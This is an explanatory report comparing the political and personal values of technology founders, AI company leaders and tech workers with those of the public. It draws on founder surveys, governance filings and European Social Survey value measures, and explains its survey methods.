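# How the values of technology founders and AI elites differ from those of the public

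## Who might steer advanced AI and how their values are measured

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The people who found, finance, run and staff those companies decide a good deal about how the systems behave, what they refuse to do and who may use them. Political scientists, psychologists and some of the communities concerned have gathered evidence, often for other purposes, that bears on how closely these few people's values resemble everyone else's. The evidence covers some kinds of people much better than others.

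Who steers AI matters more the more power it gives them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that people who gained power through AI could use the same advantage to keep it, so any harm might last a very long time. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and nonplus admits that it rests largely on gut estimates. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Routes through company leaders alone come to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Presidents and party leaders may therefore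 matter more than any founder, although one of the two largest routes involves an elected leader working with an AI company.

A small group is also likely to hold a narrower range of values than humanity as a whole. In *The value of moral diversity*, the research group Forethought gives the hypothetical example of a moral outlook held by one person in 10,000. A group of 25 people drawn at random from humanity would have about one chance in 400 of including anyone who holds it. A group that took power would probably not be drawn at random. Forethought expects its members to be close-knit and from similar backgrounds, as the employees of one AI laboratory are. How much the members of an elite differ from one another therefore matters, as well as how far their average is from everyone else's.

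### The groups and their routes of influence

Founders and chief executives have the most direct way to steer advanced AI, which is formal control of the companies that build it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The share carries no claim on profits, so the founders can give away most of their wealth (each has pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock) and keep the votes. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders. Elon Musk needs no such agreement at SpaceX, by then a rocket and AI company, where he was to control more than 82% of the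 voting shares when it listed in June, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

Founders also have influence outside their own companies. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, point to personal wealth, which is especially useful under the American system of campaign finance, and to the power to move investment and jobs. They also cite employers' leverage over their workers' politics and the reach of their products. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked their visitors to contact Congress about a copyright bill the companies opposed, and support for the bill collapsed. Self-regulation is a newer source of influence. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It leaves audits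 to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

Investors decide which companies can afford to compete, but their influence after that is less clear. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic stock that has no votes except where the law requires them, Lichtenberg reports, and buyers of the public shares will generally be unable to change the outcome of any vote. Large cash reserves also make a company less dependent on its investors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors' values probably affect which companies they fund more than what a well-funded company then does, at least where founders have kept control.

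Research staff influence AI through their work. They choose training data, draft the rules a model should follow and design the tests it must pass, and no chief executive can check all of it. Because their skills are scarce, they can also threaten to leave. At Anthropic they also have formal influence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share gives its trustees no economic stake, elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz notes.

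Two communities have had more influence on AI safety than their size would suggest. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The rationalists are a community around the sites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten that cares about better reasoning and took up AI risk early. The two communities have had influence mostly by supplying many of the arguments for treating advanced AI as dangerous, and through some of their members going to work on it. They might also have influence through seats on governing bodies, though it is easy to infer too much from a person's past jobs. The chair of Anthropic's trust, Neil Shah, was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. The other trustees in October 2026 were a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security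 think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

These groups overlap. A researcher may own stock and attend effective altruist meetings, and a founder may have done both before starting a company. Here, "AI elite" means the founders, executives, major investors and senior researchers with the most influence over advanced AI, whatever other groups they belong to.

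There is less evidence about the values of people with more influence over AI. Nobody appears to have published a survey of the values of the people who run the leading AI companies, or of their largest investors, so any description of those values has to rely on proxies.

| Group | People whom researchers have asked directly | Stand-ins for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and chief executives | American technology founders in general, in 2017 | Public statements and political donations of AI leaders |
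| Investors | No comparable survey | Political donations; surveys of wealthy people and campaign donors |
| Research staff | AI researchers, mainly about AI itself | Technology workers picked out of general population surveys |
| Effective altruists and rationalists | Community members who chose to answer open surveys | The wider membership, for the few who hold senior posts in AI |

Technology founders can be a misleading stand-in for the people who might steer advanced AI, because the founder of a payroll software company may have little in common with someone who set out to build superintelligence.

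### Values, predispositions, policy attitudes and forecasts

A value is a lasting view of what matters or how people should live. A predisposition is a general leaning, such as deference to authority or trust in markets, that shapes opinions on many policies. A policy attitude is support for or opposition to a specific policy, and a forecast is a belief about what will happen. Someone might care about personal independence (a value), trust markets more than officials (a predisposition), oppose a law that makes ride-hailing companies treat drivers as employees (a policy attitude) and expect the law to put drivers out of work (a forecast).

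Surveys mostly collect policy attitudes because people find them easy to report. A single policy attitude is poor evidence of a person's values. Someone who cares most about the incomes of the poor might oppose a law only because of a forecast about jobs, and would switch sides on learning that the forecast was wrong.

Predispositions help to explain why a group's attitudes can look inconsistent. Broockman and colleagues draw on earlier research that links each predisposition to a particular area of policy. People who are more authoritarian, meaning more punitive toward those who depart from established norms, tend to hold conservative views on abortion and gay rights. People who view markets and entrepreneurs warmly tend to dislike regulation. An industry that attracts people who are low in authoritarianism and warm toward markets will look left-wing on some questions and right-wing on others,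 without its members contradicting themselves.

Values are not always easy to separate from forecasts and predispositions. Ferenstein, a co-author of that research, argues in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that a "radical optimism" about the future ties founders' opinions together. Much of this optimism looks like a forecast that innovation will leave most people better off, and a person could hold or drop that forecast without changing what they care about. But optimism that persists through every disappointment is more like a predisposition.

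Disputes about AI are especially prone to this confusion because they depend so much on what the technology will be able to do. For example, two people might agree that cars should be driven by whichever kills fewer people, humans or software. One expects software to pass that test within two years and wants to prepare for a ban on human driving. The other thinks it will take thirty years and calls the plan reckless. They disagree only in their forecasts. A third person would keep human drivers even if the software were plainly safer, because they value being in charge of their own life for its own sake. This person differs from the other two in values, so accident statistics won't settle the disagreement.

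The same ambiguity ran through a public argument among AI leaders in November 2026 about whether humanity should hand decisions over to machines. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presents a conflict over what people ought to want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and Alexandr Wang of Meta replied to talk of this kind that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead presents Amodei, Wang and Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing that humans should keep authority, but differing on whether people could give it up or lose the ability to use it. Both readings have some support. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide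 worse, which is the third driver's position, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who considers the expectation of a handover extremely common in AI safety circles, said, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." A survey that asked only whether people expect a handover would not distinguish those who think it would be good from those who don't.

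Surveys can measure values more directly by telling respondents which facts to assume. "Suppose an AI system made fewer fatal errors than doctors. Should a doctor still have the final word?" does this, while "Should hospitals let AI make decisions?" leaves each respondent to imagine a different AI system.

### Who answers a survey

Researchers who want to describe a group need a sampling frame, a list of people from which to draw respondents. The industry database Crunchbase is a reasonable one for technology founders. Broockman and colleagues used it for their 2017 survey, in which they tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives and got 691 responses, a response rate of 16%.

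A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The error is the share who don't answer multiplied by that difference. Suppose 60% of the founders who reply favour some tax, but only 50% of the rest do. With a response rate of 16%, true support is 0.16 × 60 + 0.84 × 50, or about 52%, so the survey overstates it by about eight points. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing respondents with everyone on the survey list on traits the list records, such as how much money a company has raised. They cannot do the same for values, because the list does not record them.

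Effective altruists and rationalists have no membership list. Organisers post a questionnaire where members will see it, and anyone who wants to can fill it in, so the sample is self-selected. Nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it, so the response rate can't be calculated. Committed members are presumably more likely than casual ones to spend half an hour on the questions. Collecting more responses reduces random error but doesn't correct for this self-selection.

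### How large a gap is

Studies use different scales, so a gap of one point may be enormous in one and trivial in another. The standardized gap, which statisticians write as d, puts them on a common footing:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically fall from their group's average. The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within each of the two groups. When the groups are the same size, it is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations.

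In an invented example, founders and members of the public rate how important it is to help people in other countries, from 0 to 10. The founders average 6, the public averages 5, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, so d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. Psychologists commonly call this a medium-sized gap. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 80%. A randomly chosen founder would then score higher than a randomly chosen member of the public about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ, so a person's group is only a weak guide to their answer.

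The same gap looks bigger in relative terms at the extremes. On these figures, about 2.3% of the public and 6.7% of founders would score 9 or above, so passionate internationalists would be almost three times as common among founders. Gaps in percentage points need care because they depend on the cutoff, even if nobody's opinion changes. If the question had been yes-or-no and everyone above 5 had said yes, 50% of the public and 69% of founders would have agreed, a gap of 19 points. With a cutoff of 9, the gap would be about four points.

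A value of d does not explain the gap. Some or all of the gap may be a composition effect, which arises when one group has more men, graduates, young people or rich people than the other.

### Which public

"The public" may mean a founder's compatriots or all of humanity, and the choice can change the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American founders average 3 out of 10 on the importance of tradition, Americans as a whole 5 and the world's adults 7, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The founders are then one standard deviation below Americans as a whole and two below the world's adults. The gap can also change direction. If founders average 6 on the importance of free speech, Americans 7 and the world's adults 5, founders value it less than Americans do on average but more than the world's adults do. Psychologists have faced a similar problem because they have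 drawn most of their subjects from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

The right comparison depends on who ought to have a say, which data cannot settle. For an American law on campaign money, Americans are the natural comparison group. For AI systems that will affect people everywhere, it is harder to justify leaving out the roughly 95% of humanity who live elsewhere. Their governments have had little part in decisions so far. Görgen describes those of the Global South as watching from the sidelines while American executives and their president settled the terms. Yet the surveys focus heavily on Americans. Broockman and colleagues analysed only US citizens and residents, so their results cannot show how the head of a Chinese AI company compares with the Chinese public, or with anybody else.

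## A survey of technology founders, donors and the American public

In the last week of February 2017, Broockman and colleagues asked three groups of Americans the same political questions: founders and chief executives of technology companies ("founders"), political party donors, and members of the public. Nearly everyone answered within the same few days, so the groups were reacting to the same news. The results are still the best direct evidence of what technology founders want from government.

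The researchers began with 8,499 people whom Crunchbase listed as founders or chief executives in 2013. After interviews and small pilot surveys, they publicly filed their predictions and the questions that would test them, then sent the main survey to a fresh group from the same list. A questionnaire with dozens of items will produce a few striking patterns by chance, and filing a plan in advance makes it harder to build a theory around them. Of the 691 people who replied, the 603 US citizens and residents make up the founder sample.

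The researchers mailed letters to 16,400 people who had donated to only one party, half of whom were in the top 1% of donors by amount. The 1,152 who answered (7%) had an average age of 63, and about half said they were millionaires. The public sample consisted of 1,636 people recruited through a commercial survey company, with quotas for education, gender, race and party. It included only about 70 millionaires.

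Founders leaned heavily towards the Democrats, with 75% backing Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump and 9% backing Trump. Broockman and colleagues therefore mostly compare founders with other Democrats. Comparing founders with Americans in general requires looking at the results for both parties.

### Four areas of policy

The researchers combined related questions into four scales, each running from 0 (the most conservative answers) to 1 (the most liberal). The "globalism" scale covers trade, immigration and attention to problems abroad. The averages below come from the regression tables of Broockman and colleagues, with the regulation scale reversed so that a higher score always means a more liberal answer.

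| Group | Redistribution | Social issues | Globalism | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Democratic donors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Democrats in the public | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Independents in the public | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Republicans in the public | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Republican donors | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
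| Millionaires in the public | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The average American must fall between the average Republican and Democratic citizens. Founders fall in that range only on redistribution, where they are near the Democratic end. They are more liberal than the average Democrat on social issues and globalism, and more opposed to regulation than the average Republican. Malhotra told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*, that technology elites are also more liberal than traditional Democrats on redistribution, but the averages don't support this, since founders score about the same as Democratic citizens and well below Democratic donors.

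Broockman and colleagues do not report standardized gaps, but their regression results imply that the public's standard deviation on the social issues scale is about 0.3. That would put founders roughly 0.6 standard deviations from the average Democrat and 1.5 from the average Republican, both large gaps for political attitudes.

On the individual redistribution questions, 82% of founders agreed that the government should make sure every American has health coverage, even if that means higher taxes. On federal spending on the poor, 59% wanted more and only 6% wanted less. Founders also supported taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and above $250,000 (76%). The tax figures are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because the printed question refers to "raising tax money through" such taxes, and someone content with existing rates could have said yes. The health care question is better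 evidence because it explicitly mentions higher taxes.

On social issues, 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% put gun control ahead of gun rights, 79% considered abortion a matter of personal choice and 67% opposed the death penalty.

Founders also favoured free trade agreements (87% called them a good thing), and 56% wanted more immigration, 15 points more than among Democratic citizens. Respondents also had to choose between protecting American jobs at the expense of living standards overseas and improving those living standards at the expense of some American jobs. Among founders, 44% put people overseas first, while more than 80% of ordinary Democrats chose American jobs, according to Good Authority's *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017), a summary that Broockman and Malhotra wrote themselves. This question comes closer than most to measuring a value because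 it spells out the consequences of each choice. Most founders favoured their compatriots, but a large minority put people overseas first, a position few Americans share.

Founders disagreed with Democrats about labour. Among founders, 82% said it is too hard to fire workers, compared with about 30% of Democratic citizens, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33%. Neither question had a middle option, so founders who thought the rules were about right had to choose one answer or the other. That probably inflates both percentages, but it cannot explain why founders and Democrats mostly chose opposite answers.

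Demographics explain part of the difference between founders and the public. About 87% of the founders were men, and most were rich. Adjusting for education, gender, age and income reduced the gap between founders and Democratic citizens from 0.17 to 0.07 on globalism, from 0.19 to 0.13 on social issues and from 0.24 to 0.20 on regulation. The researchers describe the adjusted results as very similar to the originals, which is fair for regulation, but the globalism gap shrank by more than half. Where founders live explains little of their opposition to regulation, since the gap was just as large between founders and Democrats in the same postal district.

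### Redistribution without tight regulation

In every other group studied, support for redistribution and support for regulation went together. To check that founders really separate the two, the researchers asked people to choose one of four combinations. The figures are percentages.

| Group | Redistribute, but don't tightly regulate | Do both | Do neither | Tightly regulate, but don't redistribute |
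|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 60 | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| Democratic donors | 35 | 63 | 2 | 1 |
| Democrats in the public | 36 | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| Republicans in the public | 35 | 29 | 27 | 9 |
| Republican donors | 21 | 3 | 75 | 2 |
| Millionaires in the public | 30 | 32 | 29 | 9 |

Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, calls the founders' favourite combination "liberal-tarianism" and describes it as unique to them. It is unusual for a majority of any group to choose this combination, but about a third of ordinary Democrats and a third of ordinary Republicans chose it too.

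Founders were also less likely than the public to endorse a libertarian statement, which described a society where the government provides only defence and policing and leaves people to earn what they can. Only 23.5% of founders agreed, compared with 44% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the public. Malhotra concludes that over three quarters of founders rejected libertarian ideology, but the statement described an extreme version of it. Someone who wanted low taxes, light regulation and a small safety net would also have rejected the statement.

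The public's answers to that statement also seem unreliable. Among Democrats, 44% agreed with it, which implies wanting a government with no social programmes, but when given the four combinations, 90% said they wanted to tax the wealthy to pay for such programmes. Some people agree with almost any survey statement. If this is more common among the public than among founders, the comparison makes founders look less libertarian than they are.

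Respondents also chose between making incomes as equal as possible even if growth suffers and accepting wide disparities if the economy grows faster. Ferenstein reports in his article for Brookings that 80% of founders put growth first. Among founders who identified as Democrats, 77% did, compared with 45% of Democratic citizens and 72% of Republican citizens. So founders resemble Democrats in their support for redistribution and Republicans in how they rank growth against equality. Ferenstein thinks this is because founders care more about raising general living standards than about narrowing the gap between rich and poor. That fits the answers well, and it would mean that founders and Democratic citizens support redistribution because of different values.

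### Predispositions behind the attitudes

Broockman and colleagues also measured four predispositions, one for each area of policy, to try to explain these attitudes.

The survey measured authoritarianism without mentioning politics. People chose which of two qualities is more important in a child: independence or respect for elders, self-reliance or obedience, curiosity or good manners, being considerate or being well behaved. Founders gave the less authoritarian answer 88% of the time, Democratic citizens 48% and Republican citizens 38%. This is one of the largest differences in the study, and adjusting for demographics shrinks it only modestly. It is also some of the best evidence of a difference in values, because the answers reflect what people admire in a person rather than their opinion of any law.

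The measure of cosmopolitanism is much weaker. One of its seven items asked whether people consider themselves citizens of the world. The rest asked whether they had a passport, had travelled to various parts of the world, had been to an Indian restaurant or had eaten sushi. Founders scored high, but many of these things depend on money and living in a city. The question about jobs at home and living standards abroad is a better test of whether someone gives weight to foreigners' interests.

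The survey measured racial resentment by asking people to respond to the statements that Black Americans have received less than they deserve and that they would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. Earlier research found that Americans' views on welfare depend partly on how they regard the minorities they think it helps, so the researchers expected people with low resentment to support redistribution more. On a scale where 1 means the least resentment, founders averaged 0.72, Democratic citizens 0.61 and Republican citizens 0.34.

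The survey measured the fourth predisposition, a favourable view of markets and entrepreneurs, mainly with the statement that entrepreneurs and others with new ideas "get too much credit these days". Founders rejected this far more than citizens of either party, but the statement asked them to judge their own group. A more useful result is that founders also preferred publicly funded programmes to be run by private organisations rather than by the government, while ordinary Democrats slightly preferred government-run programmes.

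Such a predisposition seems to leave most of the founders' opposition to regulation unexplained. Among the public, people with the most favourable view of entrepreneurs were 0.10 points more opposed to regulation than people with the least favourable view. Founders scored 0.25 points higher than Democratic citizens on the entrepreneur question. If the same relationship holds for founders, their warmth towards entrepreneurs would predict a regulation gap of 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025. The actual gap was 0.24, about ten times as large. The prediction is probably too low, because one crude question will miss much of a real predisposition. Self-interest is an obvious candidate for the rest of the gap.

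### Principle or self-interest

Ferenstein acknowledges a cynical reading of the results, in which founders are liberal when it suits them and oppose whatever would hurt their profits. Their support for taxes on people like themselves is evidence against the simplest version of this reading. But a founder may lose more from a strict labour law than from a higher income tax, so the researchers looked for cases where principle and self-interest would lead to different answers.

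The survey's best-known experiment is about prices. A random half of each group read that Uber, the ride-hailing company, raises its fares on holidays when demand is high, and said whether this was fair. The other half answered the same question about florists who raise the price of flowers. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing fair and 96% thought the florists' pricing fair, which suggests that they were not just defending the technology industry. Among the public, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans called the florists' pricing unfair.

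This is good evidence that founders apply a general principle about prices. It doesn't rule out an effect of loyalty to their industry, because 96% of founders approved of the florists, which left little room for higher approval of Uber. Founders may also hold the principle partly because of what they expect to happen, for example that higher fares will bring out more drivers. Among donors, 79% of Democrats and 95% of Republicans also approved of the florists.

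A similar experiment varied the kind of union. Among founders, 76% wanted private-sector unions to lose influence, and 72% wanted the same for unions of government workers. Founders have an obvious interest in weak unions at private companies but much less of one in weak government unions, so their attitude again extends well beyond their own businesses.

The researchers then varied the wording of a statement that government regulation does more harm than good. Some people saw a version about regulating "business", and others saw one about the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more opposition to regulation.

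| Group | Business | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |

Founders, Democratic donors and ordinary Democrats all became more hostile to regulation when the statement named the founders' industry, and the donors moved further than the founders did. Self-interest could explain the founders' shift but not the shift in the other two groups, since most of their members have no stake in that industry. Broockman and colleagues reasonably conclude that founders were not giving their industry special protection.

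The same figures are evidence against the idea that founders are hostile to regulation in general. When the statement mentioned only "business", founders agreed with it no more than ordinary Democrats did, and they were more accepting than ordinary Democrats of regulating banks and drug companies. The habit of agreeing with any statement may inflate the public's numbers here too, but the founders' distinctive hostility clearly depends on what the regulation is about.

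After a reviewer's comment, the researchers also compared answers on whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease for three technology products (drones, self-driving cars and internet companies' handling of data) and three other industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale where 0 means "increase" and 1 means "decrease", founders averaged about 0.28 for the other industries and 0.35 for technology. Democratic donors and citizens together averaged 0.20 and 0.25. The gap between founders and Democrats was therefore almost the same for technology as for the other industries, which is further evidence against simple self-interest as the explanation.

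But "stay the same" would be 0.5 on this scale, and both of the founders' averages are below that. Founders therefore asked for more regulation more often than for less, even of drones, self-driving cars and data. They also differed little from Democrats here, compared with the gap of about 50 points over firing workers. Founders most strongly oppose regulation of how companies hire, fire and pay, and the survey does not show that they oppose all regulation of new technology.

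None of these tests can rule out one kind of self-interest. Founders are employers, and employers in any industry benefit from weak unions, easy dismissal and freedom to set prices. The survey did not include people who run restaurants, factories or building firms for comparison, so it cannot show whether founders' views come from working in technology or from being employers. Broockman told PsyPost (2018) that more work was needed on economic elites in other industries.

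### Stanford students

In March 2018 the researchers gave the questionnaire to undergraduates at Stanford, the American university that produces the most technology founders, to test whether founders' views come only from running companies. If they do, students who have never run one shouldn't share them. The researchers got answers from 158 of the 325 computer science students they emailed and from 76 of about 150 biology students. The biology students served as a comparison because they attended the same university and had also chosen a science.

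On some questions, the computer scientists already answered like founders. Of the four combinations, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of the biologists. They were also more likely to think the florists' holiday prices were fair (94%, compared with 81% of the biologists). On the full regulation scale, however, the computer scientists averaged 0.54, which is closer to the biologists' 0.62 than to the founders' 0.40.

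Only 26% of computer science students wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with 76% of founders. Broockman and colleagues suggest that students know little about unions first-hand, and that experience or economic interest shapes their attitude later. This is plausible, and it limits what the student survey can explain, because founders differ most from other Democrats on labour. Founders' belief in free pricing seems to form early, while their dislike of unions seems to form later or to be particular to the unusual computer scientists who start companies.

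A single round of questions cannot show whether the technology industry attracts people with particular values or changes their values after they arrive. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time. *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, describes a study that does this, using a long-running German survey to track technology workers' life goals and party preferences from before university into their careers. The study could distinguish between the two explanations, although it covers workers in Germany rather than American founders.

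### Which founders the results describe

Five out of six founders whom the researchers approached did not answer, which weakens some findings more than others. The true share who favour redistribution without tight regulation would fall below half if support among the founders who didn't reply were about 48%, only 12 points lower than among those who did. A difference of that size is quite possible. Support for universal health care would fall below half only if it were about 44% among those who didn't reply, or 38 points lower. The broad finding that founders are socially liberal and accept redistribution is therefore much safer than the finding that most of them favour redistribution without tight regulation.

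The timing may have made the non-response worse, because founders who supported Trump may have been less willing to answer a survey from academics a month after he took office. The researchers point out that technology donors also favoured Democrats, so most founders probably did too, even if the survey's figure for the size of that majority is wrong.

Respondents resembled the full list in race, gender and location, but differed in what had happened to their companies. Companies that had shut down made up 9.5% of the list and about 2% of the American sample, probably because their founders' email addresses no longer worked. Broockman and colleagues expect this to tilt the sample towards successful and influential people. However, founders whose companies had gone public or been acquired were also underrepresented, at 16% of the list and 5% of the sample, and they will include many of the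 richest founders. Reweighting the answers to correct for such differences did not change the results, but reweighting only helps if the founders who answered think like those with similar companies who did not.

The people who run AI companies are even further from the typical respondent, a millionaire with a company of about 100 employees. The respondents' companies had raised $19.6 billion in total, and Anthropic alone had raised about seven times that by late 2026. The list also dates from 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the closest topic to AI in the questions was self-driving cars.

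The survey's age is a serious problem for its findings on party and policy. By January 2025, Bill Gates had expressed surprise at the "significant right-of-center group" in Silicon Valley (Fortune, 2025). Malhotra suspected in 2023 that technology elites were becoming more conservative on issues besides regulation, but had no survey evidence. The founders' attitudes to raising children have probably changed less than their attitudes to the Democratic Party, since predispositions are supposed to last, but nobody has surveyed these founders again to check.

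No later survey appears to repeat the design. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (Kovács and Sels, 2025) covers the most similar group of people. Kovács and Sels matched founders in Crunchbase to voter registration records and identified the party affiliation of 2,292. People of the same party started companies together more often than chance would predict, even after accounting for age, gender, location and industry, so the founders of any one company may be more alike than founders in general. But party registration doesn't show what founders think about unions, foreigners or equality.

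In 2024 organisers of a group called VCs for Kamala surveyed the venture capitalists who had signed its pledge to support Kamala Harris. Quartz reports that 96% felt aligned with Harris's views on social and economic issues, as would be expected of people who had already pledged to support her. To learn how founders' values compare with the public's now, someone would have to survey founders from a list like Crunchbase again and ask the public the same questions.

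## Technology workers in European population surveys

A survey of a single industry can be skewed if people with strong opinions about it are more likely to reply. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by picking out the technology workers in a survey of the general population, such as the European Social Survey. Every two years since 2002, its interviewers have questioned about 1,500 people in each participating country on subjects from health to immigration. According to the survey's *The Human Values Scale*, national teams select people aged 15 and over at random, whatever their job, from lists of individuals, households or addresses.

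People can still refuse to take part. The organisers aim for a response rate of at least 70%, according to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey's values questionnaire. But whether developers answer a general survey probably has little to do with their views on technology.

This approach finds very few founders. If one adult in 10,000 had founded a technology company, the first nine rounds, with more than 425,000 interviews, would have included only about 40 such people, scattered over 16 years and dozens of countries. Job codes are also broad. Someone who trains a leading AI model and someone who maintains a supermarket's payroll software may both count as software developers, and the head of an AI company would probably count as a manager.

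### Ten values and how the survey measures them

Every round includes a set of questions by Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he argues for measuring values directly, because answers about particular issues shift with events. One popular measure, for example, sorted people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by asking which goals their country should put first. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was the bigger problem at the time.

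Schwartz derived ten values from three universal human requirements: meeting biological needs, coordinating with others and keeping groups going. The last column paraphrases the questionnaire's short descriptions of people who hold each value.

| Value | Goal | A person who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Likes to make their own decisions |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Looks for adventure and takes risks |
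| Hedonism | Pleasure | Takes every chance to have fun |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Hopes others will notice their success |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Wants to be rich, and wants others to obey |
| Security | Safety and stability | Wants a strong state that defends its citizens |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking rules | Follows rules even when unobserved |
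| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Keeps up family or religious customs |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Is loyal to friends |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Wants equal treatment for everyone in the world |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, as when professional success also brings authority over others. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who always seeks novelty will find it hard to preserve old customs. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

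In the version that the survey used until recently, the interviewer reads out 21 descriptions of people and asks how much each person is like the respondent, with six possible answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". This is easier than rating abstract words such as "freedom", and the interviewer never has to say that the questions are about values. Schwartz simplified the original descriptions until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel could understand them all.

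Some people say that almost every description fits them, while others give few high ratings. Researchers correct for this by centring the scores, which means subtracting each respondent's own average. For example, one person might give self-direction a 5 and average 5 across all the descriptions, while another gives it a 4 but averages 3. The first has the higher raw score, but after centring the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second puts self-direction ahead of other things. Centred scores therefore measure priorities, and no group can be above average on everything. If some people really care more about all ten values, centring hides that difference.

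The scores are also noisy, since most values get only two descriptions. GESIS reports reliabilities between 0.40 for tradition and 0.72 for achievement in the 2012 round, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes standardized gaps look smaller than they are:

observed d = true d × √reliability

Self-direction has a reliability of 0.50, so a true gap of 0.5 between developers and the public would show up as about 0.35.

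### Developers and other technology workers

*The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) compares the values of technology workers with those of other Europeans, using survey rounds from 2012 to 2020. A conference version, *The High-Tech Elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2023), uses standard statistical definitions to identify specialists in information and communications technology, then separates the developers, who design and build systems, from the people who maintain them. The second group includes IT support staff and quality assurance specialists, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025).

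The researchers compared technology workers with the general population and with other high-status occupations, such as managers and professionals. Their regressions compared people within the same country and survey round, so a Swedish developer was compared with other Swedes. This matters because GESIS tested the questionnaire on 54,673 people in 29 countries and concluded that average scores are comparable within a country but not between countries.

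European technology workers valued openness to change, individualism and universalism more than the public did, and conservation less. Developers' values differed from those of people in other occupations and of other technology workers. The non-developers in technology had much the same values as managers and professionals. An average for all technology workers therefore describes both groups poorly, and surveys that don't separate them will probably understate how unusual developers are.

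In the conference version, technology specialists scored higher than the public on universalism but lower on benevolence, whereas people in other high-status occupations differed from the public in the same direction on both values. The combined self-transcendence score hides this pattern because the two differences partly cancel out. Be'ery and Epstein think it may reflect a cosmopolitan wish to improve the wider world more than one's immediate community.

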